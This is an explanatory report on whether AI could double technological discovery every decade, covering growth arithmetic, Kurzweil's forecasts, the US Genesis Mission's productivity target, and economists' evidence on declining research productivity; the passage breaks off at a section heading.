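# Whether AI could sustain a doubling of technological discoveries every ten years

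## What a ten-year doubling means and where the claim comes from

Economists attribute much of the long rise in living standards to research, through which people find better ways of making things, so the same work yields more. Artificial intelligence (AI) has begun to do some of that research. This has revived an old forecast that the world's discoveries, or the technology built on them, could double every ten years. Some people expect AI at roughly today's level to be enough, while others expect the doubling only with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including research.

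Recent results make the forecast look reasonable. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists some recent work by AI systems. It includes a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under an outside force, a computer-checked proof of a conjecture about quantum speed-ups, faster methods of multiplying matrices, and draft patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system.

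The history of research points the other way. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues found that keeping up Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found the same pattern in crop yields and medicine. For the economy as a whole, *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) uses their work to suggest that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years, so that a given amount of research produces half as much growth as it did 13 years before.

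Genewein and colleagues know this history but think AI may add research effort faster than progress requires it. The number of human researchers behind Moore's Law took about four decades to grow 18-fold. If usable computing power grows as fast as they estimate, the number of artificial researchers that a fixed budget can run could grow as much in a little over a year. They limit the argument to the thinking part of research, because artificial researchers still have to run experiments and collect data. The dispute is therefore about how fast the research effort needed for progress rises and how fast AI can add to the supply of research.

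### The arithmetic of doubling

Anything that grows by a fixed percentage each year doubles in a fixed time. With continuous compounding, the doubling time in years is 69.3 (100 times the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the growth rate in per cent. A ten-year doubling therefore needs continuous growth of 6.9% a year, or a rise of about 7.2% from one year to the next. At that pace a quantity grows eightfold in thirty years and about a thousandfold in a century.

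The technology level, written A, is how much an economy can produce from given inputs. If a bakery finds a better process and bakes twice as much bread with the same staff, ovens and flour, its technology level has doubled. Nobody can observe A directly for a whole economy, so economists use total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that in 2025 the output of private businesses outside farming rose by 2.6%, while their combined labour and capital rose by 1.7%. TFP growth is the difference, 0.8% after rounding. TFP is an imperfect measure of technology because it also changes when firms waste less or gain from larger scale, and when resources shift from one use to another.

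Research effort, written S, is the amount of research work that people or AI systems do, in units of an average human researcher. Research productivity is the growth rate of technology divided by that effort. Turned round, the definition becomes an equation:

growth rate of A = research productivity × S

Moore's Law shows how research effort and research productivity can move in opposite directions. Chip density grew by a steady 35% or so a year while research effort rose 18-fold, so research productivity must have fallen to about one-eighteenth of its old level. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists at least five ways of measuring research productivity and notes that they do not move together. Papers per researcher, for example, have risen sharply. The same work reports that some economists dispute the long decline in research productivity, and that others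 have criticised their alternative explanations.

If TFP grows by 1.25% a year, technology doubles in about 55 years, so a ten-year doubling requires about 5.5 times that rate. The 1.25% baseline may be a little high. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts average US TFP growth at 0.9% a year for 1987 to 2025, and at that rate a doubling takes 77 years and the necessary speed-up is nearly eightfold. There is a case for the higher figure, though, because the Bureau counts research and development as capital and so attributes part of what research achieves to inputs rather than to TFP. Bloom and colleagues add that part back when they use the Bureau's series.

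If research productivity held still, 5.5 times today's effort would be enough. Since it has been falling, effort would have to keep climbing for as long as the doublings went on. (The better-known idea of "a century in a decade" is more demanding still, and MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, reckon that it would take far more than ten times current research effort.)

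### Four claims that sound alike

"Discovery will double every decade" can mean at least four things:

- The stock of discoveries, everything found so far, doubles each decade.
- The yearly number of new discoveries doubles each decade.
- The technology level doubles each decade.
- Research productivity doubles once.

An invented example shows how far apart the claims are. A world has made 100 discoveries and has been adding 25 a decade. Each discovery raises the technology level by 0.5%, so technology grows by about 1.25% a year. The table shows this world over thirty years under each claim.

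| What doubles | New discoveries in each decade | Stock after 30 years | Technology level after 30 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the old pace continues | 25, 25, 25 | 175 | 1.5 |
| The stock of discoveries, every decade | 100, 200, 400 | 800 | 33 |
| The yearly number of discoveries, every decade | 50, 100, 200 | 450 | 5.7 |
| The technology level, every decade | 139, 139, 139 | 517 | 8 |
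| Research productivity, once, with the same effort | 50, 50, 50 | 250 | 2.1 |

The stock of discoveries and the yearly number double together only when each decade brings as many discoveries as all earlier time. This world is far from that point. To double its stock of 100 in the first decade, it has to make 100 new discoveries, up from 25 per decade. After that, doubling the yearly number every decade keeps the stock doubling too. If the yearly number instead doubles each decade from its current level, the stock grows from 100 to 150, 250 and then 450. Those are rises of 50%, 67% and 80%, which get closer to 100% but never reach it.

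A doubling of yearly output is also the easiest of these claims to satisfy in real data, and it can happen even as each unit of input achieves far less. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, found that the production of AI patents and publications doubles every ten years. Computing resources double roughly every two years, a 32-fold increase over a decade.

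In the technology row, the number of discoveries only has to rise to 5.5 times the old number and stay there, because each discovery is assumed to raise the technology level by a fixed percentage. Bloom and colleagues make the same assumption. They define ideas so that a constant flow of them produces constant exponential growth, and they concede that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" *Should-Read*, a commentary on the economics site Equitable Growth, reasonably questions the use of percentages as the benchmark. If each discovery instead added a fixed amount to the technology level, technology would double only when the stock of discoveries did, and a steady flow would bring ever slower percentage growth. The argument therefore depends heavily on what counts as one discovery.

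A single doubling of research productivity is the weakest of the four. If research effort stays the same, it raises growth from 1.25% to 2.5% a year, so technology doubles in 28 years. This assumes the gain lasts. If research productivity kept halving every 13 years, the gain would be gone after 13 years. The US government's Genesis Mission falls into this category because it is meant to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, according to the Department of Energy (2025).

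From here on, "a ten-year doubling" mainly means a doubling of the technology level, which is the most useful version to test. TFP provides a long statistical record of it, whereas a count of discoveries depends on what one chooses to count. The equation above also links the technology level directly to research effort, so we can calculate how much research the claim requires. Finally, the technology level bears on what most people want from discovery, which is to be able to do more with what they have. The output of papers could double every decade with little improvement in that ability.

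### Kurzweil's forecast and its record

The best-known forerunner of the claim predates today's AI. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) wrote that the overall rate of technical progress was doubling about every decade. He concluded that the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000, while the twentieth century had produced about 25 years' worth. He repeated both figures in *The Singularity*, a talk from about the same time.

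The 20,000 figure comes from adding up the progress made in each of ten decades. If the first decade runs at twice the starting pace, it brings 20 years of progress. The second, at four times the starting pace, brings 40, and the tenth brings 10,240, for a total of 20,460. If the pace rises smoothly instead of jumping at the start of each decade, the total is nearer 15,000. In an article, *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil predicted 20 years' worth of progress by 2014 and the same amount again in the next seven years.

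Nobody can check a "year of progress" without a unit. Kurzweil supplied one in the economic part of his 2001 essay, writing that the economy's underlying rate of growth would "continue to double approximately every decade". This is a much stronger claim than a steady doubling of technology, because the growth rate itself doubles and each doubling time is half the one before. It corresponds to the table row where the yearly number of discoveries doubles, which starts below the technology row and overtakes it in the fourth decade. If TFP growth had been 1.25% in 2000 and had doubled every decade since, it would have reached the pace of a ten-year doubling around 2025. TFP actually grew 0.8% in 2025.

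Kurzweil is often credited with more precise numbers, productivity growth of 7% a year in the decade to 2015 and 14% in the decade to 2025, but the forecast is the economist Arnold Kling's. In *Kurzweilomics*, Kling (2005) started from growth of 3.5% in the decade to 2005 and doubled it twice, marking the step as his own inference ("which to me would imply"). A reader then copied the numbers into a discussion on the economics site Econlib (2005). The forecast is still a fair reading of Kurzweil's 2001 essay. Kurzweil's own figure for the growth of labour productivity (output per hour of work) in the late 1990s was 2.4%, and two doublings take that to nearly 10% by about 2020.

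US labour productivity grew far more slowly than on Kling's path, which would have multiplied output per hour more than sevenfold between 2005 and 2025. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, it grew by 2.7% a year from 2000 to 2007, 1.5% from 2007 to 2019 and 2.2% from 2019 to 2025. Compounding these averages from 2005 to 2025 multiplies output per hour by about 1.4. In the last five of those years, growth was highest in 2024, at 3.0%, and productivity fell by 1.6% in 2022, according to the Bureau's yearly series, *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026).

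FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), an American think tank's review of Kurzweil's economic claims, quotes a passage from his 2024 book in which he acknowledges that measured productivity growth has slowed since the 1990s. He says this is because the statistics miss the value of digital goods that people get free or nearly free. He put the benefit of social media to Americans at over $1 trillion a year.

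This argument has some merit, but the missing output is too small to explain the gap. A trillion dollars is around 5% of the US economy, which was roughly $21 trillion when he made the estimate. To raise the measured 1.4-fold growth to Kling's sevenfold, the missing output would have to be about four times all the output the statistics count. Kurzweil argued in 2001 that official figures overlooked quality improvements worth at least one percentage point a year. Adding one point would raise annual growth since 2007 to around 3%, still far below 14%.

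A more likely explanation is Kurzweil's model of progress. In its basic form, for computing alone, computer power rises in proportion to knowledge, and new knowledge arrives in proportion to computer power, so each increases the other. Nothing in the equations makes each advance harder than the last. When Kurzweil adds rising expenditure to the model, growth speeds up. Yet 18 times as many researchers only kept chip density growing at the same rate, though chip density is a narrower measure than the computing speed per dollar that he plotted.

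The step from computing to the whole economy is even weaker. Barkley Rosser, an Econlib reader, pointed out in 2005 that the number of innovations can double without productivity growth doubling if research has diminishing returns, and that patent counts had already been rising for decades without a matching rise in productivity growth.

Kurzweil's record is a good reason to distrust predictions made by extending a curve. It is weaker evidence about what AI could add to research, because people did nearly all the research behind the figures to 2025, and those decades lacked the large new supply of research effort that AI might provide. Whether that supply could be large enough depends on what counts as a discovery, how fast research productivity has fallen, and how much effort a ten-year doubling would therefore need. It also depends on how much effort AI can provide and which parts of research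 it would leave slow. This report examines both field by field, compares the results with AI's measured effects so far, and ends by considering how long such a doubling could last.

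## Choosing what to count as a discovery

Anyone who predicts that AI will double discoveries every ten years has to say how they are measuring discovery, because existing doubling times vary widely. Chip density doubles about every two years, so a ten-year doubling would be a severe slowdown. The number of scientific papers already doubles about every 12 years, which is close to the predicted pace. US total factor productivity (TFP) takes about 55 years to double, so doubling it in ten would be more than five times the usual pace.

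### How fast the usual measures have grown

The table lists six common measures, fastest first. The last column gives ways in which each can rise although nobody has discovered anything.

| Measure and period | Doubling time (yearly growth) | What it captures | What it misses | What else can raise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density, since 1971 | 2 years (35%) | Progress on one hard engineering problem | Speed, price and energy use | Quoting only the densest part of a chip |
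| Scientific papers worldwide, 1900–2015 | 12–13 years (5.4–5.8%) | The amount of published research | How much each result matters | Splitting one result into several papers |
| US patents granted, 1980–2020 | 16 years (4.4%) | Inventions that someone thought worth protecting | Most basic science, and trade secrets | Looser legal rules, filing to block rivals |
| US income per person, since 1870 | 35 years (2%) | What people can afford | Free goods, leisure, much of the gain in health | More machinery per worker, more people in work |
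| US crop yields, 1960–2015 | 46 years (1.5%) | Food from a given area of land | Cost, labour, pollution | More fertiliser or water |
| US TFP, baseline used here | 55 years (1.25%) | Output from given labour and capital | Free goods, discoveries not yet in use | Busier factories in a boom |

The 12-year doubling time for papers comes from *Could AI slow science?*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. They also report that the number of papers published each year rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, or one doubling every 13 years or slightly less. The US patent office granted about 62,000 patents for inventions in 1980 and about 352,000 in 2020. Some of that growth came from court rulings that allowed patents on genetically engineered organisms and much software.

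The crop figure is a middle value. American corn yields grew 2% a year, from about 55 bushels per acre in 1960 to 168 in 2015, while wheat yields grew at roughly half that rate.

Chip density can grow much faster than TFP because a better product raises TFP only in proportion to its share of output. If chips made up 1% of output, improving them by 35% a year would add roughly 0.35 percentage points to TFP growth.

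Papers come closest to doubling every ten years. The number published each year has grown by 70 to 80% in an average decade since 1900, and because that growth has been so steady, the total ever published has grown at about the same rate. Papers have therefore nearly met even the most demanding version of the claim, in which the total doubles every decade. This happened for over a century without any help from AI, so we would learn very little about what AI could do by counting papers as discoveries.

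### More papers without more breakthroughs

Publication has grown exponentially, and research spending by the seven largest funding countries grew fourfold between 2000 and 2021. Yet on the measures Narayanan and Kapoor could find, progress has been constant or has slowed. They call this mismatch the "production-progress paradox".

Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen surveyed scientists, asking them to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s. The scientists rated the older and newer discoveries as about equally important in physics, chemistry and medicine, although research had expanded enormously over that period. The number of Nobel prizes does not grow with the number of good discoveries, so the survey can show whether the best work got better, but not whether there was more of it. Older discoveries have also had more time to prove important. Still, the prize committees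 had a much larger pool to choose from by the 1980s, which one would expect to yield better winners.

The dates of the prize-winning work are harder to interpret. Matt Clancy, whom Narayanan and Kapoor cite, found that about 90% of the discoveries that won in 1970 came from the preceding 20 years, compared with 50% in 2015. Perhaps great discoveries have become rarer, or the committees take longer to recognise them. The wait would also lengthen if scientists made more prizeworthy discoveries than there were prizes, which would be a sign of faster progress.

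Other researchers have looked for novelty in the papers themselves. Park and colleagues counted a paper as disruptive if later papers cited it without also citing the older work it drew on. The disruptive share fell as the number of papers rose, so the number of breakthroughs stayed roughly constant. But citation habits have changed over the decades, and some critics attribute the decline to an error in handling the data. The measure also misclassifies AlphaFold, the Nobel-winning AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as not disruptive. Milojevic counted the distinct phrases in paper titles. Their number rose until the early 2000s and has since fallen, which may mean fewer new ideas or only more standard wording.

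Narayanan and Kapoor's remaining evidence is the fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found. These measures all have different faults, so a single mistake is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is very clear that progress has fallen relative to the people and money that go into it, but less clear what has happened to total progress.

If we count breakthroughs as discoveries, even constant progress would fall far short of a doubling every ten years. If scientists had made the same number of breakthroughs every year since 1900, and none before, the total would now take another 126 years to double. The number of papers would have doubled about ten times since 1900.

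Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the growing number of papers is slowing science. Scientists can read only so much, so in a crowded field they keep citing the work they already know and tend to overlook new ideas. Universities that reward publication also push researchers towards safe projects. If they are right, a rising paper count could be a sign that science is slowing, and AI that makes papers easier to write would worsen the problem.

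They doubt the more common explanation, that scientists have already made the easy discoveries, because new fields keep opening up with easy discoveries of their own. New fields also matter for measurement, since anyone who had listed the fields to track in 1900 would have left out computer science and molecular biology.

### The Genesis Mission and its target

The US government has made a ten-year doubling official policy, so choosing a measure is a practical problem for its officials. *Launching the Genesis Mission*, a White House executive order of 24 November 2025, directed the Department of Energy to build a platform that joins federal supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and robotic laboratories. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 national challenges for the platform and 270 days to try to show it working on at least one of them.

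The doubling target comes from a Department of Energy press release, *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), issued the same day as the order, which does not contain the target. Officials have since applied it to different things. In March 2026 Darío Gil, the mission's director, spoke of doubling the productivity and impact of science R&D spending, according to Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026). By June he was applying it to the country's entire "trillion dollar-a-year R&D engine", according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade*. Private companies carry out about two thirds of that trillion dollars of research.

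The mission is small relative to such a target. According to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026), federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to it after a year, and industry partners had committed another $2.5 billion, mostly in computing and access to AI models. The total is less than 1% of annual national research spending. If American research became twice as productive, it would be hard to tell how much of the gain came from the mission.

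The Department of Energy's account of the first year, *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), mostly records activity. It lists 297 research projects at 369 institutions and a new supercomputer. The number of challenges grew from 26 to 33, and a single $293 million call for proposals drew more than 5,000 submissions. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reports that the October awards included $159 million for larger second-phase projects.

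Gil's main message at the anniversary was that the mission needed more money. He told Wilkinson that it was making good progress but "limited by funding". Both chambers of Congress had rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would allow about $468 million for related work. Gil also disputed reports that his office was diverting other research funds to the mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

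Projects and supercomputers are inputs to research, so counting them does not show whether research has become more productive. Measuring productivity requires a unit of output and a starting level, and neither appears in the order, the press release or the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* website. The cost is also uncertain, since Gil declined to give an expected total in FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026). The order requires a yearly report to the president on results, including "measurable scientific advances, publications, and prototype technologies". The first was due on 24 November 2026.

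The starting level matters because research productivity may be falling. If it halves every 13 years, as one estimate from the previous section has it, it will be at 59% of today's level after a decade. A "doubling of productivity within a decade" could mean reaching twice today's level, which would require AI to make research 3.4 times as productive as it would otherwise have been. It could also mean doubling the level research would have reached without AI, in which case officials could declare success with productivity only 17% above today's level.

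The department did ask scientists how to measure success when it gathered more than 400 university and philanthropy leaders in February 2026. The Department of Energy's *Summaries of Participant Breakout Sessions* (2026) records their views. Participants strongly agreed that publications and citations were poor measures of productivity, though the executive order lists publications among the results to report. They preferred to count new capabilities, technologies that reach practical use, and progress on the national challenges. Some wanted deliberately "fuzzy" metrics, so that researchers would aim at real results rather than the score. Such metrics might discourage gaming, but they would also make it very easy to claim success.

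The White House's *A New Golden Age* (2026), a broader report on science policy, uses an even looser standard. It measures success by whether researchers feel free, ten years from now, to pursue vital questions they cannot pursue today. That is a worthwhile aim, but researchers could gain this freedom without making more discoveries.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that supports the mission, pointed out that the Manhattan Project had one goal while Genesis then had 26. It urged the department to choose fewer and set numerical targets for them. Some of the challenges already have such targets. One is to deliver nuclear reactors at least twice as fast and cut their operating costs by more than half. Another is to improve the cost and reliability of electricity by at least 10%, and to make decisions about the grid 20 to 100 times faster. The target for cost and reliability is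 better than the one for speed, because faster decisions are of little use if power costs the same and fails as often.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, put more weight on institutions. In its *The Genesis Mission*, Navin Girishankar and Chris Borges write that how to define and track research output is still an open question. They would also judge the mission by whether agencies share data better and whether more universities and small firms take part. Those changes might well help research, but they are at best causes of discovery, so IFP's advice is more useful for testing a claim about doubling.

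### Ways to hit the target without more discovery

With no agreed measure, officials could pick one that flatters the mission, even without meaning to. Several candidates could double while discovery stood still:

- **Papers.** At the worldwide long-run pace, yearly output rises by nearly 80% in a decade anyway. AI would have to add very little.
- **Results that machines produce in bulk.** In an interview with Nuwer (2026), in *Darío Gil*, Gil praised AlphaFold and similar systems for raising the number of known protein structures from about 200,000 to more than 200 million in a few years. That is a thousandfold increase, or ten doublings. The structures are very useful to biologists, but biology as a whole has not advanced by anything like ten doublings. Experiments have the same problem. Girishankar and Borges mention a robot that ran 688 in eight days, more than a typical doctoral student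 runs in four years, and the number alone gives no idea of what anyone learned.
- **Speed.** People at the February meeting usually took doubled productivity to mean faster work, according to Duraisamy (2026), in *Some insights from the Genesis Mission University Summit 02/18*. Participants put the time from discovery to practical impact at around 20 years. If that delay shrank steadily to ten years over the next decade, 20 years' worth of discoveries would come into use in ten. The rate would look doubled for a decade and then drop back. People would benefit from getting each discovery sooner, but there would be no more discoveries than before.
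- **Output per dollar.** Suppose a government halves its research budget and drops the weakest projects, so that 60% of the discoveries survive. Output per dollar rises by a fifth while discovery falls by 40%. This is not a far-fetched worry, since critics in Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) found the administration's research goals hard to reconcile with its cuts to science agencies.

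### Which measures to use

The technology level remains the best measure of discovery as a whole. A paper that nobody uses does not raise it, and neither does a protein structure that leads to no drug or other product. It also includes new fields as soon as their results change what the economy can produce, so nobody has to predict which fields will matter.

The main weakness of TFP is that it lags behind discovery. If discoveries take about 20 years to have their full effect, TFP in 2035 will mostly reflect what researchers found around 2015. It will also miss much basic science, perhaps permanently. Finding out sooner whether AI is speeding up discovery requires other evidence.

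That evidence should come from a performance measure for each field. People should choose each measure and record its starting level before the decade begins. For farming, the measure could be the yield from given amounts of land, water and fertiliser, so that using more fertiliser does not count as a discovery. For computing it could be the cost of a fixed calculation, and for cancer the death rate among patients diagnosed at the same stage.

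Performance measures can mislead too. Narayanan and Kapoor use the old model of the universe, with the Earth at its centre, as a warning about AI that predicts without explaining. Astronomers kept correcting the model by adding small circles to the planets' paths, and its predictions became very accurate. Judged by predictive accuracy, each extra circle would have counted as progress. Putting the Sun at the centre would have counted for little, because the new model's predictions were about as accurate as the old one's, even though its explanation was far simpler. In fields such as cosmology and pure mathematics, where the main aim is understanding, it is probably better to have experts compare old and new discoveries, as Collison and Nielsen did, and to repeat the comparison every few years.

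Counts of papers, patents and experiments are still useful as a warning sign. They respond quickly, and they are most informative when they diverge from measures of performance. If cancer researchers published twice as many papers in 2035 as they do now, but survival kept improving at its current rate, the most likely explanation would be that AI had made papers easier to produce without making cancer easier to treat.

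## Measuring how fast research productivity has fallen

A performance measure such as crop yield shows how fast a technology is improving. To tell whether research is getting harder, we also need to know how much research the improvement took. Bloom and colleagues compared the two for computer chips, four crops, several areas of medicine, more than a thousand companies and the US economy as a whole. They found that research productivity had fallen steeply in nearly every case. Other economists accept that growth now takes far more research than it used to, but they disagree about why, and the reason affects how much AI could achieve.

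### How the measurement works

The method has three steps:

1. Measure progress as a yearly growth rate, for example of chip density or TFP.
2. Measure research effort by dividing research spending by what a university graduate earned in the same year. The result is the number of researchers the money could have hired.
3. Divide the growth rate by that number to get research productivity, then repeat the calculation for later years.

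A hypothetical industry spends $10 million a year on research when graduates earn $10,000, so it has 1,000 "effective" researchers. Its technology improves by 5% a year. Forty years later, it spends $400 million a year and graduates earn $80,000, so it has 5,000 effective researchers. The technology still improves by 5% a year, so research productivity has fallen to a fifth of its original level.

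Research spending has to be divided by wages, not just adjusted for inflation. As a country gets richer, researchers' pay rises faster than prices, so the same number of researchers costs more each year. If spending were adjusted only for inflation, research would seem to become less productive even when a fixed team kept technology growing at the same rate. Dividing by wages also means that if laboratories expand by hiring less able people at lower pay, those people add less to measured research effort.

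Many economic models assume that research productivity is constant, so that a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at a fixed percentage rate forever. If that were true, the ratio in the third step would stay flat.

### Chips as a worked example

To measure research effort on chips, Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip equipment from around the world. Effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while chip density grew by a steady 35% a year. Research productivity, which is growth divided by effort, therefore fell by a factor of 18. That is 6.8% a year, which halves research productivity every ten years. If it had stayed at its 1971 level, the extra effort would have raised growth to 630% a year, and chip density would have doubled about every six weeks.

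The growth figure is solid, but the measure of effort is open to question because chip companies do research on many things besides fitting more transistors on a chip. Semiconductors made up 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 and 8% in 2010. When Bloom and colleagues count only the share of each firm's research that matches its share of semiconductor patents, research productivity falls 8-fold instead of 18-fold. With a broader count of research, it falls 26-fold.

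Measured by Intel's spending alone, research productivity has fallen 347-fold, so Nintil, a research blog, asks whether some companies have become worse at research. But Intel had only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971, so much of that fall reflects Intel's own growth. The industry-wide estimates are more reliable because they include the firms that did most of the early work, such as Fairchild. Even the smallest industry-wide estimate of the fall implies that research productivity halves every 14 or 15 years.

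### Crops, medicine and companies

The other cases vary much more. The table gives a selection.

| Field and period | Research effort | Research productivity | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 1971–2014 | 18 times higher | 18 times lower | 10 years |
| Corn, seed research only, 1969–2009 | 23 times higher | 52 times lower | 7 years |
| Corn, with crop protection, 1969–2009 | 5 times higher | 12 times lower | 11 years |
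| Cotton, with crop protection, 1969–2009 | 1.7 times higher | 1.7 times higher | None: it rose |
| New drugs, 1970–2015 | 9 times higher | 5 times lower | 20 years |
| Cancer, counting all papers, 1975–2006 | 3.5 times higher | 1.2 times lower | 116 years |
| Cancer, counting clinical trials, 1975–2006 | 14 times higher | 5 times lower | 12–14 years |
| US economy, 1930s to 2000s | 23 times higher | 41 times lower | 13 years |

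Research productivity for corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat fell by an average of about 6% a year, counting only research on the seeds themselves. Including research on weedkillers and pesticides reduces the average decline to about 4% a year. Cotton is the only clear exception to the decline, and only when that research is included.

The medical cases are useful because they do not measure progress in percentages, and percentages can make a steady flow of improvements look like a slowdown. Bloom and colleagues measure progress in drugs by counting the new ones that US regulators approve each year. That number showed very little trend after 1970, although research effort rose ninefold. By 2007 research productivity had fallen to an eleventh of its 1970 level, then recovered to about a fifth by 2014. So the use of percentages cannot fully explain the decline, although a count of drugs ignores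 how much good each one does.

Bloom and colleagues measure progress against cancer and heart disease in years of life saved. They multiply the share of deaths that a disease causes by the years of life an average victim loses and by the percentage fall in the disease's death rate. They measure research effort by counting either all medical papers on the disease or only those that report clinical trials.

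Cancer research became more productive from 1975 until the mid-1980s, then its productivity declined sharply. The years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published trial fell from more than eight in 1985 to just over one in 2006. For breast cancer, they fell from around 16 to less than one. Bloom and colleagues conclude that ideas in some fields may become easier to find before they become harder. A forecast for AI should allow for this, since AI might open up fields where ideas are still becoming easier to find.

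The exact cancer figures deserve little weight, though, because any inflation in the number of papers would make research look less productive than it is. The estimated overall fall also ranges from 1.2-fold to almost fivefold, depending on whether papers or trials are counted.

For companies, Bloom and colleagues compared research spending with growth in sales, stock-market value, employment and sales per worker. On average, research productivity fell by about 9% a year, so a firm needed about 15 times as much research to grow at the same rate as 30 years earlier. These figures probably overstate how much harder discovery has become, because young firms tend to grow more slowly as they get bigger, regardless of how their research goes. Measured by sales, research productivity rose at between 12% and 22% of firms, depending on how long the firms were tracked.

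### The economy as a whole

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that new fields keep bringing easy discoveries, which could offset a decline within every existing field. But research productivity has fallen across the whole economy, so new fields have not fully made up for old ones.

Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in the United States fell about 41-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. Research effort rose 23-fold, while total factor productivity growth fell by somewhat less than half. Research productivity declined by a little over 5% a year on average, which means it halved every 13 years, so the country would have had to double its research effort every 13 years just to keep growth constant.

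The rate of decline has varied a lot around that average. Between the 1960s and the 2000s research productivity fell eightfold, which again means halving about every 13 years. But between the 1980s and the 2000s it fell only 1.7-fold, or one halving in about 26 years, partly because of a burst of TFP growth in the 1990s. Anyone who thinks the recent past is the better guide could reasonably use a much slower decline.

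The measure of effort is also rough. It includes spending on software, films, music and books, and software spending has probably grown faster than research proper, which would exaggerate the fall in research productivity. It leaves out research in other countries, although American firms use foreign discoveries too, and this omission probably understates the fall. Researchers may also duplicate one another's work as their numbers grow. When Bloom and colleagues make a moderate allowance for this, the halving time rises from 13 years to 17.

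### Less able researchers

Research productivity may have fallen partly because the average researcher has become less able. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, found that the share of American workers employed in research had tripled since the 1960s. If the people best suited to research were already doing it, this expansion must have brought in less able people. They estimate that the average ability of researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017.

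Ekerdt and Wu inferred researchers' ability from pay, because nobody measured it directly over that period. People who left research for other work earned less than researchers who stayed, which suggests that those on the edge of a research career were less able than the average researcher. The gap between high and low earners in research also widened, as one would expect if it had begun to admit a broader range of people. Ekerdt and Wu then built a model of how people choose university and research careers, and adjusted it until it matched these patterns.

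In their model, the main cause is the growth of universities. Research now employs a smaller share of graduates, but there are far more graduates, and the average graduate is less exceptional than in 1960. Bloom and colleagues adjust for wages by dividing spending by the pay of an average graduate, but this does not solve the problem. If the average graduate has become less able, the calculation overstates how many researchers of 1960 quality the money could hire. They acknowledge this weakness in their wage figures.

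Pay is an imperfect guide to research ability, but test scores support the finding. In an appendix updated in July 2026, Ekerdt and Wu compare two large surveys that followed young Americans, one starting in 1979 and the other in 1997. Scientists and engineers in the later group had lower and more varied scores on an aptitude test, while other workers' scores did not change in this way.

If ability halved over 57 years, it fell by about 1.2% a year. Subtracting that from the 5.3% yearly fall in research productivity leaves 4.1%, so most of the decline remains, and the halving time rises from 13 years to about 17. The part that Ekerdt and Wu attribute to falling ability should be temporary, because average ability stops falling once the research workforce stops growing as a share of all workers. Allowing for this raises their model's forecast of long-run growth in income per person by half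 a percentage point a year.

### The case that ideas are not getting harder to find

Bloom and colleagues infer the production of ideas from growth, and their method attributes all of that growth to research. An essay in the magazine Asterisk illustrates the problem with an example from agriculture. If plant breeders kept producing better varieties but farmers did not buy them, yields would stagnate and the breeders would look unproductive.

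In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) therefore divide the process in two. Using 45 years of data on American firms, they examine how much research it takes to produce a patent and how closely a firm's patents are linked to growth in its output per worker. They find that the average number of patents per unit of research has risen and that the link between patents and growth has stayed fairly steady, but that the growth remaining after they account for patents has declined.

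Asterisk reports that, in the 2025 version of the study, the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending was about 50% higher than in 1977. The data vary too much to be sure that the ratio rose, but they rule out a collapse. If the ratio had fallen at the rate Bloom and colleagues give for the economy, it would have dropped by about 90%.

To test whether firms now patent more trivial things, Fort and colleagues counted only "breakthrough" patents, using Kelly and colleagues' method. A computer compares the text of each patent with the texts of earlier and later ones. A patent scores highly if its wording differs from what came before but resembles what came after, which suggests that it introduced something new that other inventors built on. The top 5% count as breakthroughs, including the patents for the elevator, the typewriter, the telephone and frozen food. According to Asterisk,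 firms produced about three times as many breakthroughs per research dollar as in 1977.

This is good evidence that inventors have not run out of new directions, but weaker evidence that each direction is worth as much as before, because a patent does not show how much the invention improves anything. The breakthrough score helps because trivial patents rarely have many successors, but it measures influence on later patents, not on the economy. An early patent in a fashionable field can score highly because hundreds of companies then file similar ones, even if the field adds little to what the economy can produce. Looser patent rules may also have inflated the counts.

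Counting by inventor instead of by dollar gives a different result. In their appendix, Ekerdt and Wu compare the first ten years of inventors' careers. Inventors who got their first patent in the 2010s received about 40% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for general changes over time. They also produced fewer breakthroughs, as Fort and colleagues define them. Ekerdt and Wu caution that the newer inventors may have been less experienced, not less able. Still, the threefold rise in breakthroughs does not mean that individual inventors have become three times as good.

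### Whether the economy wastes its inventions

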